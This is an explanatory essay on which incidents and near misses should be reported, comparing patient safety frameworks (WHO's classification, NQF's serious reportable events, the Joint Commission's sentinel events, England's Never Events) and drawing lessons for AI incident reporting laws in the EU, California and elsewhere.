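# Which AI incidents and near misses should be reported: lessons from patient safety classification

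## What is an incident report for, and what does a reporting threshold decide?

An incident report describes an event that harmed someone, or could have, for people who were not there and may be able to stop it from happening again. Airlines, hospitals, railways and nuclear plants have run reporting systems for decades, but reporting on artificial intelligence (AI) began later. An AI incident is an event or circumstance in which an AI system caused unnecessary harm or could have. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of one public archive of AI incidents, mentions patrol robots that warded off homeless people and a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. Volunteers have collected cases like these for years, and several governments now require AI companies to report some of them.

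Anyone who writes a reporting obligation has to decide which events count, how bad an event must be before somebody has to report it, and whether to include events that hurt nobody. Health care has worked on the same problems for more than two decades. It has tried several answers and kept figures on the results, which makes its experience useful evidence for AI even where hospitals and AI companies have little in common.

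### Learning and accountability

Incident reports serve two purposes. The first is learning, in which analysts gather accounts from many places, look for recurring causes, and warn everybody else. The second is accountability, in which an authority finds out that an organisation has harmed somebody, checks whether it took proper care, and orders a remedy or a penalty. *To Err Is Human* (Institute of Medicine, 2000), the US study that made medical error a public issue, concludes that the two purposes are compatible in principle but hard to serve at once.

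*WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems* (Leape and Abookire, 2005), written for the World Health Organization (WHO), illustrates reporting for learning with a case from intensive care. Somebody mistakenly connects an oxygen tube to an intravenous line, and air enters the patient's bloodstream. A hospital that investigates alone may tell its staff to label every tube, which is a weak fix because it depends on everyone remembering it. An agency that has received reports of the same error from several hospitals can push manufacturers to make oxygen and intravenous connectors that do not fit each other. The example of reporting for accountability is the amputation of the wrong leg. One such case is enough to suggest that a hospital's precautions are defective, and the public has reason to expect an authority to investigate.

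The purpose of reporting affects which events should be reportable. If an authority can fine a hospital for failing to report, the duty must be defined clearly enough to tell whether the hospital broke it. Deaths and serious injuries suit such a duty because, as the Institute of Medicine observed, they are easy to identify and hard to conceal. An accountability channel, whose reports can lead to enforcement, sanctions or public disclosure, therefore usually covers a short list of grave events. An analyst looking for causes has less need for a precise definition, since a vague account of an odd event is better than none, and a nurse loses nothing by reporting an event that turns out not to qualify. So a learning channel, a confidential route whose operators may not use reports to punish, usually accepts a wide range of events, including harmless ones.

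Sanctions also affect what people are willing to report. Leape and Abookire found that health care organisations often see reporting to an accountability system as all risk and no gain, and that such systems typically receive few reports. US aviation had the same problem in the 1970s. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of near misses and other incidents, mostly from pilots, started under the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots were reluctant to confide in their own regulator, so the government moved the system to NASA, which cannot discipline them. By the late 1990s NASA was receiving over 30,000 reports a year. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviewed nine safety-critical US industries and concluded that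 systems with both goals are rare, because the goals often need opposite designs.

Fear of punishment is only part of the explanation for under-reporting. Observers believed that US doctors under-reported adverse drug reactions to the Food and Drug Administration, even though reporting is voluntary and the agency has no authority over doctors. Manufacturers sent 90 percent of the roughly 235,000 reports the agency received each year in the late 1990s. The Institute of Medicine thought that people also report more when they can see that somebody uses their reports.

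Some systems attempt both purposes. Minnesota requires hospitals to report every event on a fixed list and analyse its causes, and the Minnesota Department of Health's *Adverse Health Events Chartbook* (2026) points readers to public figures for each facility. The Minnesota Medical Association's *Adverse Health Events Continue to Rise* describes the aim as a balance between quality improvement and accountability. Separate channels are therefore a practical rule with exceptions. The exceptions probably depend on whether the authority has the staff to investigate events and pass on what it learns. According to Leape and Abookire, few regulators can investigate more than a small fraction of the events they hear about.

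### From hazard to grave harm

A cracked tile on the roof of a house beside a busy pavement is a hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to harm although no event has yet occurred. If the tile slides and the gutter catches it, that is a near miss, an incident that something stopped before it reached anyone. It is also a near miss if the tile smashes on an empty pavement, because an incident can be stopped by luck. If the tile glances off a passer-by's rucksack and she walks on unhurt, the event has reached a person without causing detectable harm, which makes it a no-harm incident. If the tile breaks her collarbone, the event is a harmful incident, and if it kills her, the harm is grave.

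These outcomes differ mostly because of the wind and the timing of the passer-by. The tile and whatever cracked it are the same in each case. A city that wanted to know why its tiles crack could learn as much from a tile that landed in a gutter as from one that killed someone, and it would have many more of the harmless cases to study. This is the main argument for reporting harmless events, but it depends on near misses and actual injuries having the same underlying causes. Leape and Abookire state that experts assume this and have not proved it. If the tiles that kill people are mainly heavy ridge tiles from one manufacturer, the city will draw the wrong conclusions from a thousand reports about light tiles in gutters.

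Safety writers draw the lines between these terms in different places. The Institute of Medicine used "near miss" for errors that resulted in no harm, which would include the rucksack case. The glossary in WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) limits the term to incidents that did not reach the patient, which would exclude it. Aviation distinguishes an "incident" from an "accident". McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. Near-miss counts from different systems therefore cannot be compared until somebody has compared the definitions.

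### Thresholds and categories

A reporting threshold determines whether somebody must report an event. A category is a label added to the report afterwards, such as the kind of error, the cause or the place. People often discuss both as "classification", but a mistake in the threshold is far more serious, because an event that falls below it may leave no record to reclassify. A mistaken category can be corrected later, for example by moving a report of a falling tile from "weather" to "poor maintenance".

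*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction for AI, between legal definitions and sets of categories. A legal definition fixes who owes what to whom, so differences between jurisdictions cause friction and lawmakers must eventually reconcile them. Several sets of categories can exist side by side, because people use them to answer different questions about the same event. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists "reportable events" separately from "reportable information" among the parts of a reporting system that designers have to specify.

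A severity scale grades incidents by how much harm they did or could have done. It can serve as a reporting threshold if the law requires hospitals to report only the top grade. If hospitals must report everything, staff can grade the reports on arrival and use the scale to decide what to read first. The US Veterans Health Administration has used a grid for this second purpose. It combines severity with the likelihood of recurrence into a score from 1 (minor and remote) to 16 (catastrophic and frequent), and investigators start with the highest scores.

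Some invented numbers illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of a low reporting threshold. Suppose a city has 10,000 falling-tile incidents a year: 9,000 near misses, 900 no-harm incidents, 90 that cause less than grave injuries, and 10 that cause grave harm. One brand of roof clip causes 2 percent of the incidents at every level of severity. The city's analysts need at least two reports about the clip before they suspect a pattern, and each report takes two hours to review.

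| Owners must report | Reports a year | Expected reports about the clip | Chance of at least two | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave harm only | 10 | 0.2 | under 2% | 20 |
| Any harm | 100 | 2 | about 60% | 200 |
| Anything that reached a person | 1,000 | 20 | practically certain | 2,000 |
| Near misses as well | 10,000 | 200 | practically certain | 20,000 |

With the strictest threshold, the city will almost certainly miss the clip in any given year. Lowering the threshold to any harm makes the city much more likely to catch it, for little money. The last step, from 1,000 reports to 10,000, raises the workload from about one full-time analyst to about ten and adds nothing to what the city knows about this clip. It would help with a rarer fault. A defect behind one incident in 5,000 has about a 2 percent chance of turning up twice among 1,000 reports and about a 60 percent chance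 among 10,000. The right threshold therefore depends partly on the rarity of the faults the city hopes to catch. If the city lowers the threshold and hires nobody, its single analyst has 12 minutes for each report, which is too little time to make much use of the extra reports.

The example favors low thresholds in two ways. It assumes that the clip causes the same share of near misses as of deaths, and that owners report everything they should. The written rule only loosely determines a system's capture rate, which is the share of incidents it records. New York and Colorado both required hospitals to report in the 1990s. New York received about 20,000 reports a year, while Colorado received 17 in its first two years and, a decade later, more than 1,000.

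Minnesota and Pennsylvania show how widely reporting thresholds vary in the United States today. Minnesota has a high threshold, a list of 29 kinds of event. The Minnesota Department of Health counted 589 of these events in its latest 12-month reporting year, down from 624. Pennsylvania has a very low threshold, and its facilities must report all events that harm a patient or could harm one (Ro, 2026, *Analysis of Serious Medication Error Events Reported to PA-PSRS in 2025*). *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) gives a total of 326,672 reports for 2025. Pennsylvania has a little more than twice Minnesota's population but received about 550 times as many reports. Only 4.0 percent of Pennsylvania's reports, about 13,000, concerned what the state calls "serious events". The low threshold adds the other 96 percent, and their value depends on what the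 state's analysts can do with them.

People who run reporting systems told the Institute of Medicine that they would rather have good information on fewer cases than poor information on many. Gailmard and colleagues expect volume to be a problem for AI reporting too, because broad or ambiguous duties could swamp a system with inconsistent data. But any threshold favors some purposes over others. One that suits an authority looking for negligence will probably be too high for an analyst looking for faulty clips. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, advises lawmakers to state the outcome they want and derive the threshold from it.

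### How both fields got here

When the Institute of Medicine released *To Err Is Human* in late 1999, at least a third of US states already had some form of medical harm reporting, but few analysed the reports for trends. The Institute recommended a nationwide mandatory system for deaths and serious harm, with separate voluntary systems for less serious events. Pennsylvania went further, and the Patient Safety Authority's *Annual Report* calls it the only state that mandates reports of safety events regardless of severity. That duty took effect in 2004, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania’s patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024*. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) urged more analysis of near misses. England and Wales set up a national learning system, Denmark passed a reporting law, and WHO issued draft guidelines in 2005 and commissioned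 an international classification so that countries could compare their data. In WHO's 2020 guidance, its patient safety envoy, Liam Donaldson, called the experience disappointing compared with aviation's. He wrote that health systems had become fairly good at spotting trends and new sources of risk, but much less good at turning reports into lasting reductions in harm. His reasons included fear of retribution and more reports than anyone could properly investigate.

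AI incident reporting began with individuals who kept lists of failures on Google Docs and GitHub. In November 2020 McGregor introduced the AI Incident Database, modelled on aviation's records and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It held more than 1,000 reports, most of them press articles. Several reports can describe one incident, and 18 of them concerned the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. By 2024 the database had more than 3,300 reports and 96 named submitters, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). It still had no investigators like aviation's, and Wei and Heim judge that such databases often lack the information needed to learn safety lessons. Governments have since begun to require some reporting. In 2023 China ordered providers of generative AI to report illegal content, and in 2024 the EU included a duty to report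 "serious incidents" in its AI Act. California followed in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on the most capable models. As of November 2025, only these three jurisdictions and South Korea had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. New York has since adopted California's definition of a reportable event. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU, California and New York laws each define a narrower term but not the word "incident" itself.

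## How does the World Health Organization's framework define incidents and near misses?

WHO defines a near miss as an incident that did not reach the patient. This definition and those of the other kinds of incident come from WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009), which resulted from a classification project that WHO began in 2005. Researchers still use the framework's terms, but some define them differently, and WHO has since changed some of the definitions.

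### How WHO's experts settled the terms

When work on the World Health Organization's framework began, health care had many definitions of basic safety terms and little agreement on them. Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues (2009), in *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, cite a survey that found 17 definitions of "error" and 14 of "adverse event", and another review that found 24 definitions of "error". A companion paper of the same title, by Sherman, Castro and colleagues, compares this with medicine in 1837, when the English statistician William Farr complained that doctors had three or four names for one disease and used one name for several diseases. Farr later helped prepare a uniform list of causes of death, which grew into the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Patient safety had no equivalent, so nobody could easily combine what hospitals, insurers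 and coroners each knew about harm.

In 2002 WHO's member states asked it to develop global norms for patient safety. WHO then assembled a drafting group of experts in patient safety, classification, health informatics, patient advocacy, law and medicine. The group built on four existing systems, some of which had ties to its members. It agreed on concepts before choosing labels for them. For example, it first settled the concept of failing to carry out a planned action as intended, or applying an incorrect plan, and then called it "error".

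The group tested its draft with a Delphi survey, in which experts comment on a draft and then comment again after the organisers revise it. Thomson, Lewalle and colleagues (2009), in a third paper with the same title, report that 253 experts answered the first round, but only about 76 of them (30 percent) answered the second. In the first round, 14 percent thought the framework lacked at least one main class, although most of them wanted an extra item inside an existing class. Respondents also wanted a clearer account of what the classification was for and how detailed it would be. Responses were more positive in the second round, but the group still made significant changes afterwards, including to the main classes.

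A separate meeting of experts in 2008 led the group to add two concepts to the 46 it had already defined. Native speakers of French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean also checked that the terms made sense in their languages. Most of the 250-odd experts commented on an early draft, not on the framework that WHO released. Their answers are good evidence that specialists found the approach acceptable, but they don't show whether two people reading the same report would choose the same term, which researchers studied later.

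### Where the lines fall

WHO defines an incident as any event or circumstance that caused, or could have caused, unnecessary harm to a patient. The word "unnecessary" excludes harm that is part of proper treatment, such as a surgeon's incision. Intent makes no difference, so the definition covers honest mistakes, broken rules and deliberate abuse.

WHO illustrates the main kinds of incident with a unit of blood meant for somebody else:

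- Staff connect the blood to the wrong patient's line but notice before the infusion starts. This is a near miss.
- The blood enters the patient and happens to be compatible. This is a no-harm incident.
- The blood is incompatible, and the patient dies of the reaction. This is a harmful incident, which WHO also calls an adverse event.

A near miss differs from a no-harm incident in whether the event reached the patient, and a no-harm incident differs from a harmful one in whether the event harmed the patient. Neither distinction depends on how dangerous the event was. The blood that staff disconnected in time might have killed someone, while a no-harm incident can be as trivial as a vitamin pill given an hour late. The terms therefore make a poor severity scale, since it would rank the blood error below the late pill. *Effectiveness of New Tools to Define an Up-to-Date Patient Safety Risk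 Map*, a protocol for research in primary care, nevertheless uses them as one.

It is harder to judge whether an incident reached the patient when the mistake is an omission. WHO counts failing to order a necessary test as an error, but there is nothing on its way to the patient for anyone to intercept. The sensible reading is that an omission reaches the patient once the patient has gone without the care. Forgetting to order the test is then a near miss if the doctor remembers on the day it is due, but not if the doctor remembers three months later.

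WHO's fourth term, the reportable circumstance, covers situations with significant potential for harm in which no incident occurred. Examples are an intensive care unit that stays badly understaffed for a whole shift, and a defibrillator that staff bring to an emergency and find broken, although nobody ends up needing it. The framework contradicts itself by listing the reportable circumstance as a kind of incident and then defining it as a situation without one. The broad definition of an incident doesn't resolve this, because an understaffed unit is a "circumstance" that could have caused harm and would therefore count as an incident.

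WHO's 2020 guidance on reporting systems still leaves unclear whether hazards count as incidents. It divides incidents into near misses, no-harm incidents and harmful incidents, and leaves out reportable circumstances. But its glossary defines an incident as a deviation from usual care that injures a patient or poses a risk of harm, and expressly includes hazards. Two hospitals could therefore both follow WHO and disagree on whether a broken defibrillator counts as an incident. The glossary also limits "adverse event" to preventable harm, which the 2009 definition did not.

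### One medication error under three sets of terms

*Patient Safety: Important Definitions* (2019), a briefing by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) for a seminar in Salzburg, uses many of the same words differently. It treats incidents and near misses as separate kinds of "patient safety event", so a near miss is not an incident. The Institute of Medicine applied "near miss" to any error that did no harm.

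The table uses one invented error as the example for all three sets. A doctor prescribes a low dose of a blood pressure drug, and the pharmacy also stocks a tablet ten times as strong in an almost identical box.

| What happens | WHO's term (2009) | IHI's term | Institute of Medicine's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two boxes sit side by side, and nobody has yet confused them | Reportable circumstance | No term of its own | None, since nobody has made an error |
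| The pharmacy sends the strong tablets, and a nurse notices before giving them | Near miss, which is an incident | Near miss, which is not an incident | Near miss |
| The nurse hands them over, and the patient sees that they look wrong and refuses them | Probably a near miss | No-harm incident | Near miss |
| The patient swallows one and shows no effect | No-harm incident | No-harm incident | Near miss |
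| The patient swallows one and faints | Harmful incident | Harm incident | Adverse event |
| The patient swallows several and dies | Harmful incident | Harm incident | Adverse event |

WHO and the IHI briefing both define a near miss as an event that did not reach the patient, but they apply this test differently. The IHI briefing gives a patient's refusal of a wrong drug as an example of an incident, presumably because the event has reached the patient once the tablet is in their hand. In WHO's example of a near miss, staff had already connected blood to the patient's line. By WHO's reasoning, then, an event reaches the patient when the drug enters the body.

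These differences can greatly change a hospital's figures even when its safety is the same. Suppose a hospital has 100 such mix-ups in a year. Nurses catch 60, patients refuse 10, patients swallow 25 without effect, and 5 cause harm. Under WHO's terms, the hospital had 100 incidents, of which 70 were near misses. Under IHI's, it had 40 incidents and 60 near misses. Under the Institute of Medicine's, it had 95 near misses.

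Researchers also mix definitions from different organizations. In *Perceptions of the general public and physicians regarding open disclosure in Korea*, the interviewers gave participants WHO's definition of an incident and the Institute of Medicine's definition of a near miss. A US index of medication errors is closer to WHO's framework. *Application of the emergency medical services trigger tool to measure adverse events* quotes its first three categories: circumstances that could cause an error, errors that did not reach the patient, and errors that reached the patient without causing harm. The researchers had to adapt these categories because ambulance crews often spend too little time with patients to learn the outcome. They put unclear outcomes in the "no harm" category and then counted that category as harm.

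### Why WHO says that this is not a classification

The WHO framework also sorts information about an incident into ten classes, which the medication error can illustrate. The *incident type* is medication. If the patient faints, *patient outcomes* cover the faint and its severity. *Patient characteristics* include age and diagnosis, and *incident characteristics* include the ward and the time. The lookalike boxes are *contributing factors*. A complaint or an extra night in hospital is an *organisational outcome*. *Detection* covers how staff discovered the mistake, and *mitigating factors* cover whatever limited the harm, such as a colleague withholding the next dose. Treatment and an apology are *ameliorating actions*, and moving the boxes apart is an *action taken to reduce risk*.

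The group arranged about 600 concepts within these classes but fully defined only the key ones, as Sherman and colleagues acknowledge. The 48 definitions include the names of the ten classes and basic words such as "patient" and "health", and leave most of the detailed categories undefined. That is one reason WHO described the framework as "not yet a complete classification". WHO goes further on its web page for the framework, where it says the framework "is not a classification" and calls it an information model.

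Another reason is that the categories overlap. A strict classification puts each item in exactly one place, but WHO's framework allows several incident types for one event. Runciman and colleagues give the example of a wrongly set infusion pump that delivers too much sedative and stops a patient's breathing, which belongs under both "medication" and "equipment". Using both categories is reasonable if the aim is to find every pump problem later, but anyone who adds up the categories to get the number of incidents will count this one twice.

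The main type can change with the outcome. WHO describes a patient on a blood-thinning drug who slips on the way to the bathroom at night. If the patient is unhurt, the incident is a fall. If staff find the patient unconscious on the floor the next morning, WHO suggests that the main type is probably "clinical management" and that the fall becomes a contributing factor. An analyst who searches only the main type for falls would miss some of the worst falls.

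WHO never finished the classification. In 2020 it called the work lengthy and complex, and gave three reasons for the framework's limited uptake: many reporting systems already existed, the framework served purposes beyond incident reporting, and few people knew about it. Sherman and colleagues had foreseen the first problem in 2009, when they warned that users might not think it worthwhile to change established systems.

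Part of the plan survives in ICD-11, the current edition of the disease classification, which has codes for patient safety events and near misses. *The three-part model for coding causes and mechanisms of healthcare-related adverse events* explains how coders describe a harmful event by linking three codes, one for the health care activity that caused the harm, one for how it did so, and one for the injury. For the strong tablets, these would be the drug, the overdose and the faint. Hospitals can therefore record harm in the same system as diagnoses, although they can record less about the circumstances and remedies that the ten classes cover.

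### Cutting the form down to eight fields

A nurse at the end of a shift is unlikely to work through 600 concepts, so in 2011 WHO started a project to find the smallest set of information that a useful report needs. The resulting Minimal Information Model has a basic version with eight fields: the patient's age and sex, the time, the place, the agents involved (such as a drug or device), the incident type, the outcome, the actions that followed, and the reporter's role. An advanced version has ten fields because it replaces the agents with separate fields for causes, contributing factors and mitigating factors. Both versions also include a free-text account.

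The reduction is a drawback for near misses in particular, because neither version of the model has a field for detection, which was a separate class in the 2009 framework. If a nurse caught the strong tablets because they were the wrong colour, that is perhaps the most useful fact in the report, but in the basic version it will probably appear only in the free text.

WHO tested the model against forms already in use. In a first comparison of reports from Belgium, Canada, Denmark and Japan, the details varied greatly but the broad categories were more consistent. In 2015 WHO and the European Union reviewed 407 reports in 25 formats from ten European countries, seven of which already collected everything in the model. Only four countries took part in a later exercise in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and all four met the basic version.

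These results suggest that countries can agree on which fields a reporting form should have. They provide little evidence on whether staff fill in the fields consistently, or whether anyone learns from the reports. The European review found that the learning component of the reporting systems was of very limited use, and WHO concluded that the fields on causes needed more work.

### Adapting the framework and grading harm

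Researchers who wanted to use the full framework had to fill gaps in it first. *Operationalising the World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety* (Mitchell and Faris, 2018) adapts it to study Australian coroners' files on deaths after medical or surgical complications. Mitchell and Faris found that many items had no definition, that the order of the categories was unclear, and that the categories were neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Their version has nine classes. It leaves out patient and organisational outcomes, since every patient in the files had died, and adds coroners' recommendations. They defined every item they used, divided incident types into three levels, and let coders record up to four incidents for each death. Their data dictionary covers one kind of case in one country, which gives some idea of how much work a universal classification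 would have required.

WHO's framework has five degrees of harm: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. The three middle degrees combine how bad the symptoms are, how long they last and how much treatment they require. Runciman and colleagues thought that recording these separately would be better in principle, but found that they overlap too much in practice. The combined scale can give odd results. A small but permanent loss of function counts as moderate harm, while an emergency that needs a life-saving operation counts as severe even if the patient recovers completely.

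England and Wales were producing about 100,000 incident reports a month, too many to investigate one by one, so analysts needed a reliable way to pick out the worst. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* (Cooper, Williams and colleagues, 2018) responded to this need for a better scale with a search of 18 databases, which found 21 different approaches to grading harm in primary care. Fourteen used the treatment the patient needed, eleven used the severity of symptoms, and eleven used their duration. Among the scales written specifically for primary care, four classed a hospital admission as severe harm and two classed it as moderate. Comparing "severe" incidents across studies that use different scales is therefore close to meaningless.

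Only six of the 21 approaches considered psychological harm. WHO's definition of harm includes fear and grief, but Cooper and colleagues found that WHO's five grades of harm cover only physical outcomes. Their own scale also grades psychological harm, including distress to relatives. It has a grade for reports with too little detail and another for incidents in which somebody's action prevented harm. In their example of prevented harm, a receptionist issued a prescription for two tablets a day instead of one, and a pharmacist noticed the error and corrected it.

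WHO's scale would grade that prescription as "none", the same as an error that was never going to hurt anyone. The new grade separates the two, but it does not correspond to WHO's near miss. WHO's definition depends on whether the event reached the patient, while Cooper and colleagues' grade depends on whether somebody's action averted the harm. If a patient swallows the strong blood pressure tablet and a doctor treats them before any symptoms appear, the event is not a near miss for WHO because it reached the patient, but it still fits the new grade. A database needs separate fields to record both how far an event got and what stopped it from doing harm.

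Cooper and colleagues also told coders not to infer anything that a report did not state. One report described relatives who spent hours trying to obtain drugs for someone dying at home. The team thought the experience must have been extremely upsetting, but graded it as mild because the report gave no evidence of lasting distress. Such a strict rule should make grades more consistent, but it would understate harm whenever the reporter wrote too little. Researchers have since used the scale in *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care*, a study of 1,000 reports about injectable medication. They changed a report's original grade if its free text described harm to the patient or family.

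### Do coders agree?

The usual measure of agreement between coders is kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance. If coders agree in a share *p* of cases and would agree in a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal when most cases fall into one category. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, doctors agreed in 92.9 percent of cases on whether avoidable harm had occurred, yet kappa was only 0.12. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 92 percent of cases, because almost all the answers were "no".

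Trained coders agree well on what type of incident a report describes. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, sorted 300 Australian investigations by WHO's incident types. Two researchers coded 20 together for practice and then 40 separately, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.95 for the main type and 0.82 for the next level of detail. Kappa was 0.73 in both *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, where every report fitted one of WHO's thirteen types, and *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks*, a study of reports from eight Australian hospitals.

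These figures probably overstate how consistently the categories would be applied in everyday use. The coders were researchers who had practised together or settled disagreements in advance, and the Australian investigations averaged more than 21 pages, much longer than the reports a busy ward produces. The main types are also very broad, and "clinical process/procedure" covered 51 percent of the investigations. Coders can agree on such a label without learning much about what went wrong, so the figure of 0.82 for the more detailed level is more useful.

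Agreement about harm is weaker. In *Getting the whole story*, two researchers reached an agreement of 0.63 on the level of harm in patients' complaints. The paper counted near misses as "no harm", which avoided the difficult distinction between near misses and incidents that caused no harm. In the prison study, the doctors and the research team had a kappa of 0.37 on whether avoidable harm had occurred. The doctors often saw harm where the researchers saw poor care that had caused none.

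Agreement on severity was lowest among nurses, who usually file the reports. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) gave nine written scenarios to 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals. Kappa for the degree of harm was 0.21, although nearly all the nurses had received patient safety training. Two earlier studies that used a different scale had found 0.45 and 0.48. Most of the nurses (71 percent) put surgery on the wrong part of the body in the most severe category, but they were split on a mislabelled specimen, which 38 percent rated as moderate harm and 36 percent put in the category meant for deaths.

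In one scenario, a patient received medication at the wrong time. The error had reached the patient, so it was not a near miss under WHO's definition. About 22 percent of the nurses still called it a near miss, 32 percent called it no harm, and 37 percent called it mild harm. The study used a scale adapted from the US medication index rather than WHO's, and written scenarios leave out details that a nurse on the ward would know. Even so, a rule that treats near misses differently from no-harm incidents cannot rely on the reporter's choice of label. It would be safer to ask reporters a factual question, such as whether the patient received the drug, and let an analyst apply the term.

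Training will not help much if the categories divide events in the wrong places. Jabin (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, considers a computer system that lets a doctor enter the same prescription twice before someone catches the duplicate. Depending on the scheme, a coder could classify this as a medication error, a data-entry mistake, a workflow problem or a software design fault. Jabin argues that adding finer categories does not solve this problem, because the incident arose from the interaction between the software and how people worked. Incident records also tend to describe separate events, while one software fault can affect many patients in many hospitals.

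Jabin argues the point without measuring it, and WHO partly answers the argument by allowing several types for one event. But the kappa figures for incident type cover only the main type, and a count by main type would split the duplicate prescriptions across several headings. The free-text account offers some protection against this. If analysts later discover that one version of the software lets duplicates through, they can search the old accounts for that version, whatever category the original coders chose.

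## What must hospitals report, and what may they report in confidence?

A hospital in Minnesota must tell the state if a patient is seriously harmed in a fall, and the state publishes the hospital's figures. The hospital may also send a fuller account of the fall to an organisation that keeps reports confidential and whose files courts usually cannot demand. Many health systems similarly require reports of serious events and accept confidential reports about a wider range. They differ in how they choose which events must be reported and in how they protect people who report in confidence.

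### Lists of named events

The National Quality Forum (NQF), a US non-profit that sets quality standards by consensus, issued its first list of "serious reportable events" in 2002. NQF cannot compel anyone to report, but more than 30 states and the District of Columbia use all or part of the list in their own programmes, some of which are mandatory. The latest version, in the Joint Commission and NQF's *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026), has 28 events, five of them new since the 2011 edition.

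To qualify, an event must be serious, largely preventable, and clearly tied to a patient's encounter with health care. An event is serious if the patient died, or suffered physical or psychological harm that required major treatment or made everyday tasks such as dressing harder. It is largely preventable if following accepted standards of care would probably have prevented it.

Nineteen of the events, including falls and medication errors, count only if a reviewer finds that the patient was seriously harmed. The other nine count "regardless of the outcome". They include surgery on the wrong patient, a surgical item left inside the body, and fertility treatment with the wrong donor's sperm or egg. NQF reasons that such an event points to a weakness that could seriously harm the next patient. A list of grave events can therefore include events that caused no harm, if they are easy to recognise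 and always a sign that something is wrong.

An operation counts as wrong-site surgery if the surgeon opens the wrong knee, even if the surgeon corrects the mistake during the same operation. Marking the wrong knee does not count if a colleague notices before the operation starts, and neither does scanning the wrong knee, because a scan is not invasive. The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum state that near misses qualify for the nine events, but their definitions include few of them. The wrong mark is a clear near miss, yet it is excluded. Similarly, a sponge counts as "retained" only after the surgeon has closed the skin, so a sponge that a nurse finds before then does not qualify.

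Some entries are narrow so that reviewers can apply them easily. The anaesthesia entry covers only patients who were healthy or had mild disease, presumably because it is harder to tell what killed somebody who was already very ill. It does not cover the same mistake if it kills a patient with severe heart disease, although that may count as a medication error. The entry therefore leaves out the patients whom a mistake is most likely to kill.

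England's list uses a different test. NHS England's *Never Events framework* defines a "Never Event" as an incident that is "wholly preventable" because strong national safeguards exist and every provider should have adopted them. One such safeguard is a syringe connector whose shape stops staff from giving a drug by the wrong route. Classification therefore depends on whether such safeguards exist, not on how severe the harm is. A surgical needle left in a patient counts even if it does little damage, but a fatal missed cancer diagnosis does not, because no national safeguard reliably prevents it.

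Hospitals have used the Never Events category since 2009, but it has not held up well. England's care regulator and its safety investigators found that the safeguards for some listed events were too weak to justify calling those events preventable. NHS England says that people often take Never Events for the worst incidents, and that the name encourages blame. In its 2024 consultation, only 8 percent of respondents thought the framework effective and 66 percent considered it unfit for purpose. NHS England's *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework* reports 864 responses, most of them from people who work in health and social care. The survey is less damaging to the framework than the finding about weak safeguards, because respondents chose to take part and their opinions are little evidence of whether the list made patients safer.

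In September 2025 NHS England began work on replacing the 2018 list with one that would no longer require every event to be wholly preventable. For now, hospitals must still record the events on the 2018 list. *Medical errors* (Marshall, 2026) reports a total of 403 for the year to March 2026.

NQF faced a milder version of this problem in its latest revision. It dropped two entries, care by someone impersonating a clinician and serious physical assault, partly because reviewers struggled to show that a hospital could have prevented them. A preventability test would probably suit AI incidents poorly. AI has few accepted safeguards, so the test would exclude the newest kinds of failure first.

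Lists also go out of date. NQF did not update its list from 2011 to 2025, while care moved into patients' homes and onto video calls. States that adopted the list often changed its definitions, so their figures are hard to add up or compare.

### The outcome for the patient

The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 23,000 US health care organisations and programmes, defines a sentinel event by its outcome. Its *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) defines the term as an event that reaches a patient and leads to death, severe harm of any duration, or permanent harm of any severity, excluding harm that comes mainly from the patient's illness. Permanent numbness in a fingertip would qualify, but a painful infection that clears up after a fortnight of tablets would not, because severe harm has to be life-threatening.

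An outcome test covers causes that nobody thought to list. But whether a fault leads to a reportable event can depend on luck, as with the falling roof tile.

The Commission partly makes up for this with its own list, which includes some events that count whatever the outcome. By January 2027 it will replace this list with NQF's, plus three kinds of violence against staff. The table applies both sets of rules to some borderline cases.

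| What happens | Sentinel event under the 2026 policy? | Serious reportable event under NQF's new list? |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon opens the wrong knee, notices, and closes it without lasting harm | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody marks the wrong knee, and a nurse notices before surgery | No | No |
| A patient receives incompatible blood and has no symptoms | Yes | No, because this entry requires serious harm |
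| A surgeon leaves a broken needle tip in place because removing it would be riskier | No, but the hospital must tell the patient and keep a record | Yes |
| A patient falls on the ward and breaks a toe | Yes, because any fracture counts | Only if the break hampers everyday tasks or needs major treatment |

Of the 28 events on NQF's list, 15 are new to the Commission's list, although most of those already met its general definition. The change would also apparently drop transfusions of incompatible blood that cause no harm. Trends that span January 2027 will therefore reflect changes in the rules as well as changes in safety.

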